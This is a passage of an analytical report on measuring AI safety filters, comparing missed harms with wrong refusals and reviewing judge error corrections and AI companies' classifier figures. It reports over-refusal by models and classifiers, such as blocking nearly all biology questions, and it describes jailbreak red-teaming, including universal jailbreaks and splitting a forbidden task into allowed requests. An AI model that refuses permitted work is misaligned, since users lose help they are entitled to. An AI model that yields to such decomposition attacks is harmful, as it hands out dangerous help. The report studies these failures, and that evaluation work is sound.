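The evidence on misses is weaker than the evidence on cost. Testers found one, two and five serious jailbreaks in the three newer systems, which is too few to rank them, and the tests didn't all use the same Claude model or questions. The figures suggest the two-stage systems weren't dramatically worse. However, experts outside the main testing programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find jailbreaks that worked across the target questions for the version with the small classifier.

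Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds in their design for Gemini. Their probe allows requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the higher one, and sends the remaining 8% or so to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. They chose the thresholds by trying pairs on labelled data, so the probe's scores didn't have to be calibrated. Sending more requests to Flash eventually increased the error, because Flash makes mistakes that the probe would have avoided.

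### Fallback to a weaker model

A fallback makes each false alarm less harmful, so it justifies a lower threshold. Suppose an answer from the weaker model is a tenth as bad for an innocent user as a refusal, and gives a malicious user a tenth of the dangerous help. With λ = 20, the expected loss from using the fallback is 0.1(1 − p) + 2p, where p is the probability of harm. The fallback has the lowest expected loss of the three options when p is between about 0.6% and 31%.

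Without a fallback, the operator would refuse every request that scores above 5%. With one, users whose requests score between 5% and 31% get a weaker answer instead of none, but those between 0.6% and 5% get a weaker answer instead of a full one. The operator has more false alarms but less total harm, so counting only false alarms would make the change look like a mistake.

The benefit of falling back to a weaker model depends on how much that model can do. If it can give a malicious user nearly the same help as the stronger model, the fallback offers almost no protection.

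### Safe completions

A partial answer can also reduce both missed harms and wrong refusals. OpenAI calls its version a safe completion and trained GPT-5 to use it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's earlier o3 model answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a blunter version asked for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the electrical values, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

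The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a safe completion with only high-level guidance, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second, graders score each of the model's answers from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and for safety (s), and the model is rewarded according to:

reward = h × s

A dangerous answer gets no reward, however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it doesn't help. A partial answer with helpfulness h = 0.6 and safety s = 1 gets a reward of 0.6. Minor violations lower s, but not to zero, so the penalty grows with severity.

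OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The model should now judge an answer by whether it would materially lower the barrier to harm, so it can give a broad overview of how car thieves work. It should still refuse anyone who states an intention to cause harm.

The reward does not explicitly weight missed harms against wrong refusals. A very dangerous answer and a completely useless refusal both score about zero, although the dangerous answer may be far worse. If a partial answer reliably scored 0.6 and a full answer scored 1 unless it was a severe violation, the full answer would have the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a severe violation was below 40%. For the most dangerous topics, that is a much higher risk than most operators would accept.

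Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In their cleanest comparison, two versions of a model differed only in their safety training. The version trained on safe completions was safer on ambiguous prompts and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, its safe answers scored slightly higher on benign and ambiguous prompts and over a point higher on malicious ones.

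The smaller gains on benign and ambiguous prompts are the relevant ones for judging wrong refusals. The large gain on malicious prompts is weak evidence about wrong refusals because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score even when refusing is right, so a model that adds safety advice or alternatives will score higher.

Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons, the version trained to refuse more helpful in 30%, and the two tied in the rest.

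The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers. GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training, but the controlled comparison also showed a shift towards milder failures, so the training probably accounts for some of the improvement.

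*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more limited change, which steers the wording of refusals towards explanations and safe alternatives without changing whether the model refuses. This wouldn't reduce the number of wrong refusals, but it could make each one less of a problem for the user.

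## How well can the two kinds of error be measured?

Wrong refusals are easier to measure than missed harms, partly because judges agree much more on what counts as a refusal than on what counts as harm. In their 21-model audit, Al Hasan and Biswas used two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, to label every response. The two judges' wrong-refusal rates had a correlation of 0.99, but their harmful-compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.36. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B's wrong-refusal rate was 8.6% under one judge and 8.7% under the other, while its harmful-compliance rates were 0.11% and 1.12%, a tenfold difference.

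The judges disagreed mostly about answers that open with a safety warning, include partial disclaimers or help only indirectly. Systems trained to give partial answers instead of refusing will probably produce more of these answers.

The correlations somewhat overstate the contrast. Wrong-refusal rates ranged from zero to 50%, but most of the models had harmful-compliance rates close to zero, so small differences between the judges could change how the models ranked on harmful compliance. The tenfold difference is also only one percentage point, which would result if the second judge simply flagged 1% more of the safe answers wrongly than the first did. But an error of one point is serious when the true rate may be a tenth of that.

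A human check doesn't settle which judge was right. One of the researchers inspected 50 responses on which the judges were said to disagree, and reports agreeing with the first judge on 47 and the second on 41. If the judges had disagreed on all 50, the researcher could have agreed with at most one of them each time, so the two counts should total no more than 50. Either the sample included responses on which the judges agreed, or the counts are wrong.

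### Do judges catch the most dangerous errors?

Researchers can get around this problem by planting errors, so they know the right answer. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) did this with AI agents that look up patient records and place medical orders. The study took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient or a dose ten times too high. Six open-weight models then judged the originals and the copies. Each judge's score was the share of faulty copies it flagged minus the share of their correct originals it flagged, so a judge that flagged everything would score zero.

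The scores depended mostly on what the judges could see. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they scored about zero and flagged 56% of the correct runs. When they also saw the agent's actions, they caught all of the most serious errors but still flagged around 40% of the correct runs. With the full record, including the hospital database's replies, they scored 0.75 and flagged only 6% of the correct runs, but missed 6% of the most serious errors. Measuring only misses would therefore make the judges look worse with the full record than with just the answer and actions.

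Of the six judges that saw the full record, five caught all 12 errors in the top severity level. MedGemma, the only judge with medical training, missed four, all of them tenfold overdoses. But 12 errors is a small sample, so a judge that caught them all could still miss about a fifth of such errors in the long run. The severity levels also came from fixed rules that no clinician had reviewed.

The judges did worst when an agent misreported a value from the patient's record, catching only about half of these errors. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for verdicts of "safe" and found nine in which the judge noted that the value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway. Adding more judges helped little because they tended to miss the same errors. All six together scored 0.85, versus 0.81 for the best one alone. Combining a majority vote with a simple rule-based checker worked much better,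 catching 97% of the planted errors.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Even a good judge can badly distort the measured rate of a rare error. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of safe ones (its specificity). The correction given earlier for estimating how common harmful requests are also works for a judge's reports. Rogan and Gladen published it for medical tests in 1978:

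true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of safe ones. If it flags 6% of a chatbot's answers, the true rate of harmful answers is (0.06 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 1.2%. Out of 10,000 answers, about 118 are harmful. The judge catches about 106 of them but also flags about 494 safe ones.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for AI judges and show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate equals the judge's false-alarm rate divided by the sum of its two error rates, which is 0.05/0.15, or one third, for the judge above. Harmful-compliance rates are usually far below that, so a judge like this one will make most chatbots look more dangerous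 than they are.

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on a safety method for audio models, gives a real example. Human annotators labelled 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They labelled 186 unsafe, and the judge flagged 183 of those, but it also flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. This judge would therefore flag about 14% of answers from a model that never gave an unsafe one, and if it flagged 15%, the true unsafe rate would be only about 1.5%.

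As with estimates of prevalence, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. In the first example, an observed rate of 6% implies a true rate of zero if the specificity is 94% and 2.3% if it is 96%. Measuring specificity requires labelling answers by hand. With 200 hand-labelled safe answers, the true rate behind the corrected 1.2% could be anything from zero to nearly 5%. Narrowing that to half a percentage point either way would take about 10,000 such answers. Wrong-refusal rates of several per cent are less sensitive to errors in the measured specificity, and judges seem to make fewer errors about refusals.

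### When the correction fails

Some judges catch too few failures for the formula to help. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people found. If such a judge made no false alarms, a reported failure rate of 1% would mean a true rate of about 5%. In the study's main batch, the judge reported no failures, which is compatible with almost any true rate unless people have separately measured how many failures the judge catches.

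The correction can also reverse the accuracy ranking of two models. It divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so the weaker the judge, the more the correction magnifies errors in its inputs. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. The divisor was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Using one set of judge error rates for both models could give the wrong ranking with high confidence. These were exam questions, but safety judges' accuracy also varies with the model they are judging, so each model needs its own hand-labelled sample.

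### Misses that nobody checks

Reviewers usually look only at what a filter has flagged, which is enough to count its false alarms but not its misses. Medical researchers call this verification bias. For example, men have a biopsy only if their PSA level is above some cut-off, so doctors know little about how many men below it have prostate cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* states that studies with this bias overestimate the share of cases a test catches and underestimate the share of healthy people it clears.

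Suppose a filter screens 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. It flags 60 of the harmful ones and 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers who check all 1,060 flags will count the false alarms exactly, but the 40 misses are scattered among 98,940 requests that nobody has read. If the reviewers also read a random 1,000 of those, they will find no misses about two-thirds of the time. If they find one and extrapolate to all the unflagged requests, they will estimate 99 misses and a miss rate of 62%, although the true rate is 40%.

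The standard statistical corrections for verification bias are based on scaling up in this way. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, found that they don't work well when there are few false negatives, as is usual with a good filter. Reviewers can find more misses by reading the passed requests with the highest harm scores, but they will still miss harmful requests that the filter confidently scored as safe.

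*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has the same gap. Its researchers collected 6,642 answers that four models had given to harmful requests, and people rated how far each answer complied. An automatic judge had flagged all of them as harmful, but the human raters agreed on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement.) The study therefore provides excellent evidence of the judge's false alarms but none of its misses. The researchers reasonably left out unflagged answers, since most were plain refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget.

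One correction multiplies published attack success rates by the share of the judge's flags that are right. This removes the false alarms but can't add the harmful answers the judge missed, so the corrected rates may be too low.

### Test items that are too easy or too hard

A medical test looks better when a study compares very sick patients with very healthy ones than when doctors use it on doubtful cases. This is called spectrum bias, and it affects safety tests too. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put a filter called Jev in front of a small chatbot. With the filter on, the chatbot answered 0.4% of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a widely used test set, but 7.5% of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest. The filter gave the blatant AdvBench prompts an average harm score of 0.98, compared with 0.87 for the XSTest prompts.

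Pooling the two sets gives 2.4%, which mostly reflects how many prompts came from each. If the sets had been the same size, the pooled figure would have been about 4%.

Test items can also be unusually hard. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that four other judges did little better than guessing on a balanced sample of the hand-labelled answers. But one judge had already flagged every answer in that sample as harmful, so the test left out the plain refusals that almost any judge would recognise. The judges would have been right much more often on a random sample of answers. The finding is still worrying for counts of successful attacks, because those counts consist of the answers that a judge has flagged. Agreement among the judges did not guarantee that they were right either, since on several kinds of request they were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong.

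Wrong-refusal rates also depend on which prompts are tested, as the large gap between OR-Bench's hard prompts and its full set shows. An operator can largely solve this problem by sampling ordinary traffic, which is nearly all harmless. Operators have no comparable supply of real harmful requests. These are rare in the logs, the people sending them may be hiding their purpose, and the ones an operator most needs to know about are those the filter missed.

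### When experts disagree about harm

The correction formula assumes that every answer has a true label. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers sorted 240 answers into safe, harmful, and ambiguous or partial. After they settled all their disagreements through discussion, 108 answers were still labelled ambiguous or partial. The sample deliberately included many answers on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the share of such answers would be lower in an ordinary test. Even on the 132 answers labelled safe or harmful, GPT-4o matched the human label only 78% of the time.

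Agreement also depends on the subject. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), AI judges are better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

Expert ratings can be unreliable too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to agree on standards. The researchers estimated how much of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between the answers. The share was 19% on the scale for the severity of potential harm, and no higher than 30% on any of the eight scales. Anything below 40% is conventionally considered poor reliability. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations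 and suicide, and least about answers on attention deficit disorder.

Some of this may be because the answers were of similar quality, which leaves less real variation to detect. The ratings typically differed from their average by only about half a point. But the disagreement was systematic. On the scale for how clearly an answer stated the chatbot's limits, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 because few of them reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough to suggest professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Averaging the two scores gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's judgment, and recruiting more psychiatrists wouldn't show which standard is right.

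An evaluator who measures wrong refusals has to decide whether each request was harmless, and experts can disagree about that too, as they did about the cybersecurity tasks described earlier. But many requests are clearly harmless, such as asking how to kill a Python process, and an evaluator can build a useful test from those alone. A test of harmful compliance can't avoid borderline cases as easily, because any request can get a borderline answer.

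### Counting answers and refusals correctly

Even with perfect labels, the way researchers count can change the result. The simplest method treats any answer to a harmful prompt as harmful compliance. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted a prompt as answered if the response contained none of 14 refusal phrases, but they warn that answering a prompt isn't the same as giving harmful help. Without the filter, their chatbot answered 73% of the harmful prompts. One of them read 40 of those answers and found six to be safe. This suggests that about 62% of the prompts got harmful help, although with only 40 answers checked, the figure could be between 52% and 68%.

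Phrase matching can also miscount wrong refusals. The unfiltered chatbot had only three recorded refusals of safe prompts, and one of those was in fact a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties.

A second mistake is to leave refused items out of the rates. For Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, the question was whether language models could screen genetic designs for dangerous content. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of 844 protein sequences, 482 standing in for toxins and 362 harmless. Opus declined to assess 368 of the toxin stand-ins and 24 of the harmless sequences. Its error rates depend almost entirely on what happens to those refusals:

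| How refusals count | Toxin stand-ins caught | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 32 of 114 | 72% | 1.5% |
| As blocks | 400 of 482 | 17% | 8.0% |
| As passes | 32 of 482 | 93% | 1.4% |

Ali and colleagues report the first two versions, and the third can be calculated from their counts. The right choice depends on the system around the model. A refusal blocks a design if the design needs the model's approval to go ahead, but lets it through if the software carries on without a verdict. Leaving refusals out describes neither system. Counting refusals as blocks also doesn't show that the model can recognise a toxin. Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly the same miss rate as Opus when refusals counted as blocks, but it also declined to assess 38% of the harmless sequences.

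Medical researchers make a similar mistake when they drop patients whose diagnosis nobody confirmed. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that this makes a test look more sensitive than it is. With Opus, leaving out refusals gives a catch rate of 28%, which is too low if the surrounding system treats refusals as blocks (83%) and too high if it treats them as passes (7%).

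### How many trials a rare error takes

A test with no errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is about 3/n, which serves as a 95% upper limit:

| Trials without an error | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
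| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

If a judge flags no misses in 5,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 0.06%, or 600 successes per million harmful requests. This limit assumes that the judge catches every miss. If it catches only a fifth of them, the limit rises to about 0.3%.

When a test finds some errors, their number determines how precise the measured error rate is. A count typically varies at random by about its square root, so a rate based on four misses is uncertain by about half its value, and one based on 100 misses by about a tenth. If the miss rate is 0.1%, a researcher needs about 100,000 harmful prompts to see 100 misses. Researchers can get that many harmless requests from ordinary traffic, but they usually can't get that many harmful ones.

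Prompts that closely resemble each other don't count as separate trials. Ali and colleagues' screening system refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which gives an upper limit of 1.03% on its wrong-refusal rate. But 280 of those plans were the same text with a different gene name. If only the three templates behind the 288 plans count as independent trials, the upper limit is 63%. Ali and colleagues report both figures. Many safety tests also multiply a few hundred prompts by rewording them, so they contain fewer independent trials than prompts.

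Researchers can learn more from a small test by estimating how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if it hasn't yet produced one. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used between 100 and 1,000 test prompts to forecast the worst risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. With the better of two methods, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were more accurate than those from 100 at every size of the larger set. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts, using 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to predict risk in the other 70%. The set contained 25 wordings of each of 309 requests, so if wordings of the same request were on both sides of the split, forecasting was easier than it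 would be in deployment. The methods in both papers assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, but attackers have a strong incentive to write different ones.

### Why a miss rate under attack isn't a fixed property

A miss rate measured under attack depends on the attacker as well as the system. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate means little unless readers know what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursued, and what resources and information they had. They liken comparing two rates measured under different conditions to comparing the two-year survival rate for one treatment with the three-year rate for another.

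Persistence helps attackers more against some systems than against others. Suppose two systems each let through 10% of single attempts, so a test that tried each harmful request once would rate them as equally safe. In the first, every request has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, so after 20 independent attempts, 88% of the requests will have succeeded at least once. In the second, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the figure is still 10% after 20 attempts.

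More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 1,000, then 10,000 attempts at one request will produce about ten apparent successes against a model that never gives harmful help. Many tests count a request as broken after a single flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports one comparison in which the attack method with the highest reported success rate, which relied on large numbers of attempts, had the lowest rate after correction for false flags. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

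Better-funded attackers can make more attempts, and all attackers can learn from one another, so a system's miss rate can rise without any change to the system. Innocent users don't search for wordings that get them refused, so a wrong-refusal rate measured on ordinary traffic stays accurate as long as the system and its users stay much the same.

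## How do AI companies set the balance in deployed systems?

In February 2025, Anthropic announced classifiers that cut the success rate of jailbreaks against a Claude model from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, it reported that a newer version refused 0.05% of real traffic. The two refusal figures have different denominators, and refusals fell much less on a like-for-like comparison.

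### What the Constitutional Classifiers figures measure

The 86% and 4.4% are shares of jailbreak attempts, not of harmful requests in general. Sharma and colleagues took ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them automatically with known jailbreak techniques, ciphers and translations. They threw out any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so every remaining prompt was an attack that could work. An ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of these prompts, and the same model behind the classifiers to 4.4%. (Anthropic's summary mentions 10,000 prompts, while the paper seems to base the result on 5,681 that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training.)

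The 0.38 percentage points are the difference between the refusal rates with and without the classifiers on 5,000 conversations picked at random from Claude.ai. That is about 19 conversations, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. It includes any extra refusals that were correct, though ordinary traffic probably contained few of those.

In the project's best-known result, red teamers spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. That prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The 0.38-point increase comes from a later version that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic then invited the public to spend a week attacking a guarded Claude with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four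 participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had advantages that a real attacker would lack, since an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

The 0.05% refusal rate is a share of queries, not of conversations. Anthropic measured it in December 2025 by running the newer system in "shadow" on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what it would have refused. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares this rate with the earlier 0.38%. But the researchers also rebuilt the older design with a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat, and that version refused 0.073% of real traffic. The newer system's rate was only about a third lower than that, so most of the apparent improvement probably came from a different threshold and a different way of counting.

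Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate could also be at most about 0.05%. That is very low, but it is an average across all traffic. The researchers found that the probe, which contributes to the final score, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

In both years the researchers first set a limit on refusals, then tried to catch as many jailbreaks as possible within it. The limits in 2025 were an extra 0.5 points on WildChat's longer conversations, 5% on its single messages and an extra 5 points on OR-Bench. A team can use this method without stating how bad a missed jailbreak is. The drawback is that the method doesn't adjust the limit when the stakes change. A team could set the same 0.1% limit for a model that can only repeat textbook chemistry and for one that can help design a virus.

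### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic worked in the opposite order, starting from the harms it considered too serious to miss. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When a classifier fired, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened to almost every biology request, so Anthropic had in effect chosen the "flag everything" option for that subject.

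The company gave two reasons for no longer trusting a narrow filter for bioweapons. Well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research, and the model had become good enough at science to provide it. In one test, it predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell, and it beat specialised protein models without being explicitly trained for the task. Designers of both gene therapies and dangerous viruses would need this skill.

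Anthropic also considered speed. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The company was therefore choosing between releasing the model with a crude filter and not releasing it yet. Releasing it was clearly better for a programmer who never asks about biology.

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, and the figure includes correct flags, so it measures neither the rate per request nor the rate of false alarms. The average also covers everyone from biologists, who would have hit fallbacks constantly, to people who never saw one.

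In cybersecurity, Anthropic allowed more ordinary work but deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests the "safety margin" and made the margin larger than for any earlier launch. This is in effect a low threshold for blocking, which also gives some protection against attackers who disguise their requests to lower the score. An operator who tested only plainly worded requests would miss that benefit.

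Fable 5 was offline for most of June because of the US export controls. It came back on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked over 99% of attempts to use the bypass reported by Amazon's researchers. That figure covers only this technique, not cyberattacks in general. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more.

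Anthropic presumably accepted the extra false alarms partly to get the model back online, since it trained the classifier in close cooperation with the government while nobody could use the model. Stopping the bypass doesn't seem to justify them on its own, because the company itself rated the bypass as minor.

### What users complained about

Anthropic described its safeguards as "so strong that many users have complained that they are overly broad". Such complaints are evidence that the safeguards block harmless requests, but they don't show that the safeguards stop harmful ones, because a classifier that blocked requests at random would also draw many complaints.

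*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's over-blocking had become a running joke. Even after Anthropic loosened the rules, one observer said that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Others reported sessions that stopped partway through a task, which is worse than a slightly weaker answer. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said its users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

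This gives a company a strong commercial reason to reduce false alarms. Misses rarely produce similar feedback, because someone who gets dangerous help has no reason to report it. Unless the company looks for misses itself, the feedback it receives will mostly push it towards looser filters.

### An 85% fall in fallbacks

On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The company had rewritten its rules for allowed and blocked content, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new data. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

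The 85% doesn't reveal either error rate. Suppose that users send 10,000 biology requests, of which Anthropic wants to stop 1,000, and that the original classifier stopped those 1,000 and 8,500 others. After an 85% cut, 1,425 fallbacks remain. They could be made up in very different ways:

| | At launch | After the update, if it misses nothing | After the update, if it misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
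| Fallbacks | 9,500 | 1,425 | 1,425 |
| Correct fallbacks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| False alarms | 8,500 | 425 | 925 |
| Miss rate | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 94% | 4.7% | 10.3% |

Anthropic could truthfully announce an 85% fall in fallbacks in either case. The cut could avoid new misses only if at least 85% of the old fallbacks were false alarms. That is plausible for a classifier that blocked almost all of biology, but the announcement doesn't give the share of false alarms.

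Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. It gives no miss rate for either version, and "generally" could mean few misses or many. The announcement describes two different changes as if they were one. Its diagram shows the boundary between allowed and blocked content moving, which on its own would reduce false alarms but increase misses. Its text says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could reduce false alarms without adding misses. Some real improvement is likely because the classifier was retrained, but to show how much, Anthropic would have to publish the old and new miss rates on the same harmful requests.

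### Fewer interventions in cybersecurity

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, Axios reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session in cybersecurity. The 85% figure appears to be the August improvement, not a further reduction.

Axios described the 60% cybersecurity figure as a reduction in interventions, while ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* called it a reduction in false positives. The two are equivalent only if every intervention is a false positive. Suppose that, of every 100 interventions, 30 were correct and 70 were false positives. Cutting false positives by 60% would leave 28 of them and reduce total interventions by 42%, to 58. Cutting interventions by 60% without losing a correct one would leave 10 false positives, a fall of 86%.

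Some interventions also disappeared because Anthropic decided to allow the requests, not because its classifier got better at recognising them. The company now lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks searches of compiled programs, on the grounds that attackers are more likely to lack the source.

This time, Anthropic published evidence on both missed harms and wrong refusals. The classifiers scored at the top of the scale on a set of harmful cybersecurity requests. They also blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers had, though still more than Opus 5's. To measure how much defensive coding was blocked, the company sampled real traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Real traffic gives better evidence about wrong refusals than invented prompts would.

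The evidence on misses is harder to interpret. Once a classifier has a perfect score, the test can't show whether it has become slightly worse, and a perfect score on 500 requests would still be compatible with a miss rate of 0.6%. Anthropic also drew its samples of vulnerability searches from traffic that its monitoring probes had selected. If those probes share blind spots with the deployed classifiers, the requests the classifiers are most likely to miss would never be in the test.

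In its attack tests, Anthropic lets an automated attacker call the guarded model up to 400 times per task. Whenever the classifiers block the attacker, it can rewind the conversation and try again. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5 did, which suggests that Anthropic reduced false alarms without making the system much easier to break.

Outside testers from Trajectory Labs found a different weakness. In 74 hours they reported 11 possible breaks, ten of which involved splitting a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as an explanation of a type of flaw or a small utility. In four sessions they produced a working exploit, each time with a weaker second model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results unaided. Still, an evaluator who scored each request separately would have counted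 nearly all of them as correctly allowed. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can have a miss rate of zero and still let through requests that are combined into an attack.

### What the companies' reports count

Anthropic also tests the model's own refusals, without the classifiers, on harmful and harmless prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table shows harmful-response rates, calculated from Anthropic's harmless-response rates. The versions on Claude.ai have a system prompt with safety instructions, and the API versions have none.

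| Model | Harmful responses, API | Harmful responses, Claude.ai | Wrong refusals, API | Wrong refusals, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Every model gives fewer harmful responses and more wrong refusals on Claude.ai. The trade-off is good for Fable 5.1, whose harmful response rate falls by 4.86 percentage points while its wrong refusal rate rises by 0.34 points. If 1% of requests are harmful, the trade-off is worthwhile as long as a harmful response is at least seven times as bad as a wrong refusal. If only 0.1% are harmful, a harmful response has to be at least 70 times as bad.

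Anthropic gives a partial explanation for the rise in harmful responses between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the API. Most of Fable 5.1's gap with Opus 5 comes from questions about illegal drugs. The model often refused the explicit request, such as one for an injection dose, but then explained how to inject more safely. The graders deliberately counted much of this advice as harmful, although many doctors would call it harm reduction.

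These refusal rates also leave out the errors that annoyed Fable 5's users most. The model itself wrongly refused 0.59% of harmless prompts on Claude.ai, while the classifiers around it were diverting almost every biology question. A reader who looked up "over-refusal" in the system card would find the 0.59% figure and could easily assume it reflected what users experienced.

OpenAI and Google publish different combinations:

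| System | Evidence on misses | Evidence on false alarms | Data and breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, model only | Rate of harmless responses to harmful prompts | Rate of refusals of harmless prompts | Test prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with overall rates and some discussion by topic |
| Claude Fable 5.1, cyber classifiers | Share of harmful examples flagged, plus attack tests | Share of defensive work blocked | Harmful examples and sampled traffic, split by type of work |
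| GPT-5.6, main disallowed-content tests | Whether the model produced forbidden content | None | Test prompts, without the separate classifiers |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, automated safety tests | Change from the previous model | Change in unjustified refusals from the previous model | Automated tests during development |

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports both errors only as percentage-point changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro, so a one-point improvement could mean a fall from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 39%. The card describes unjustified refusals as low but gives no rate that outsiders could compare with another company's. The research on cyberattack probes for Gemini gives actual rates for both errors, so Google can measure them.

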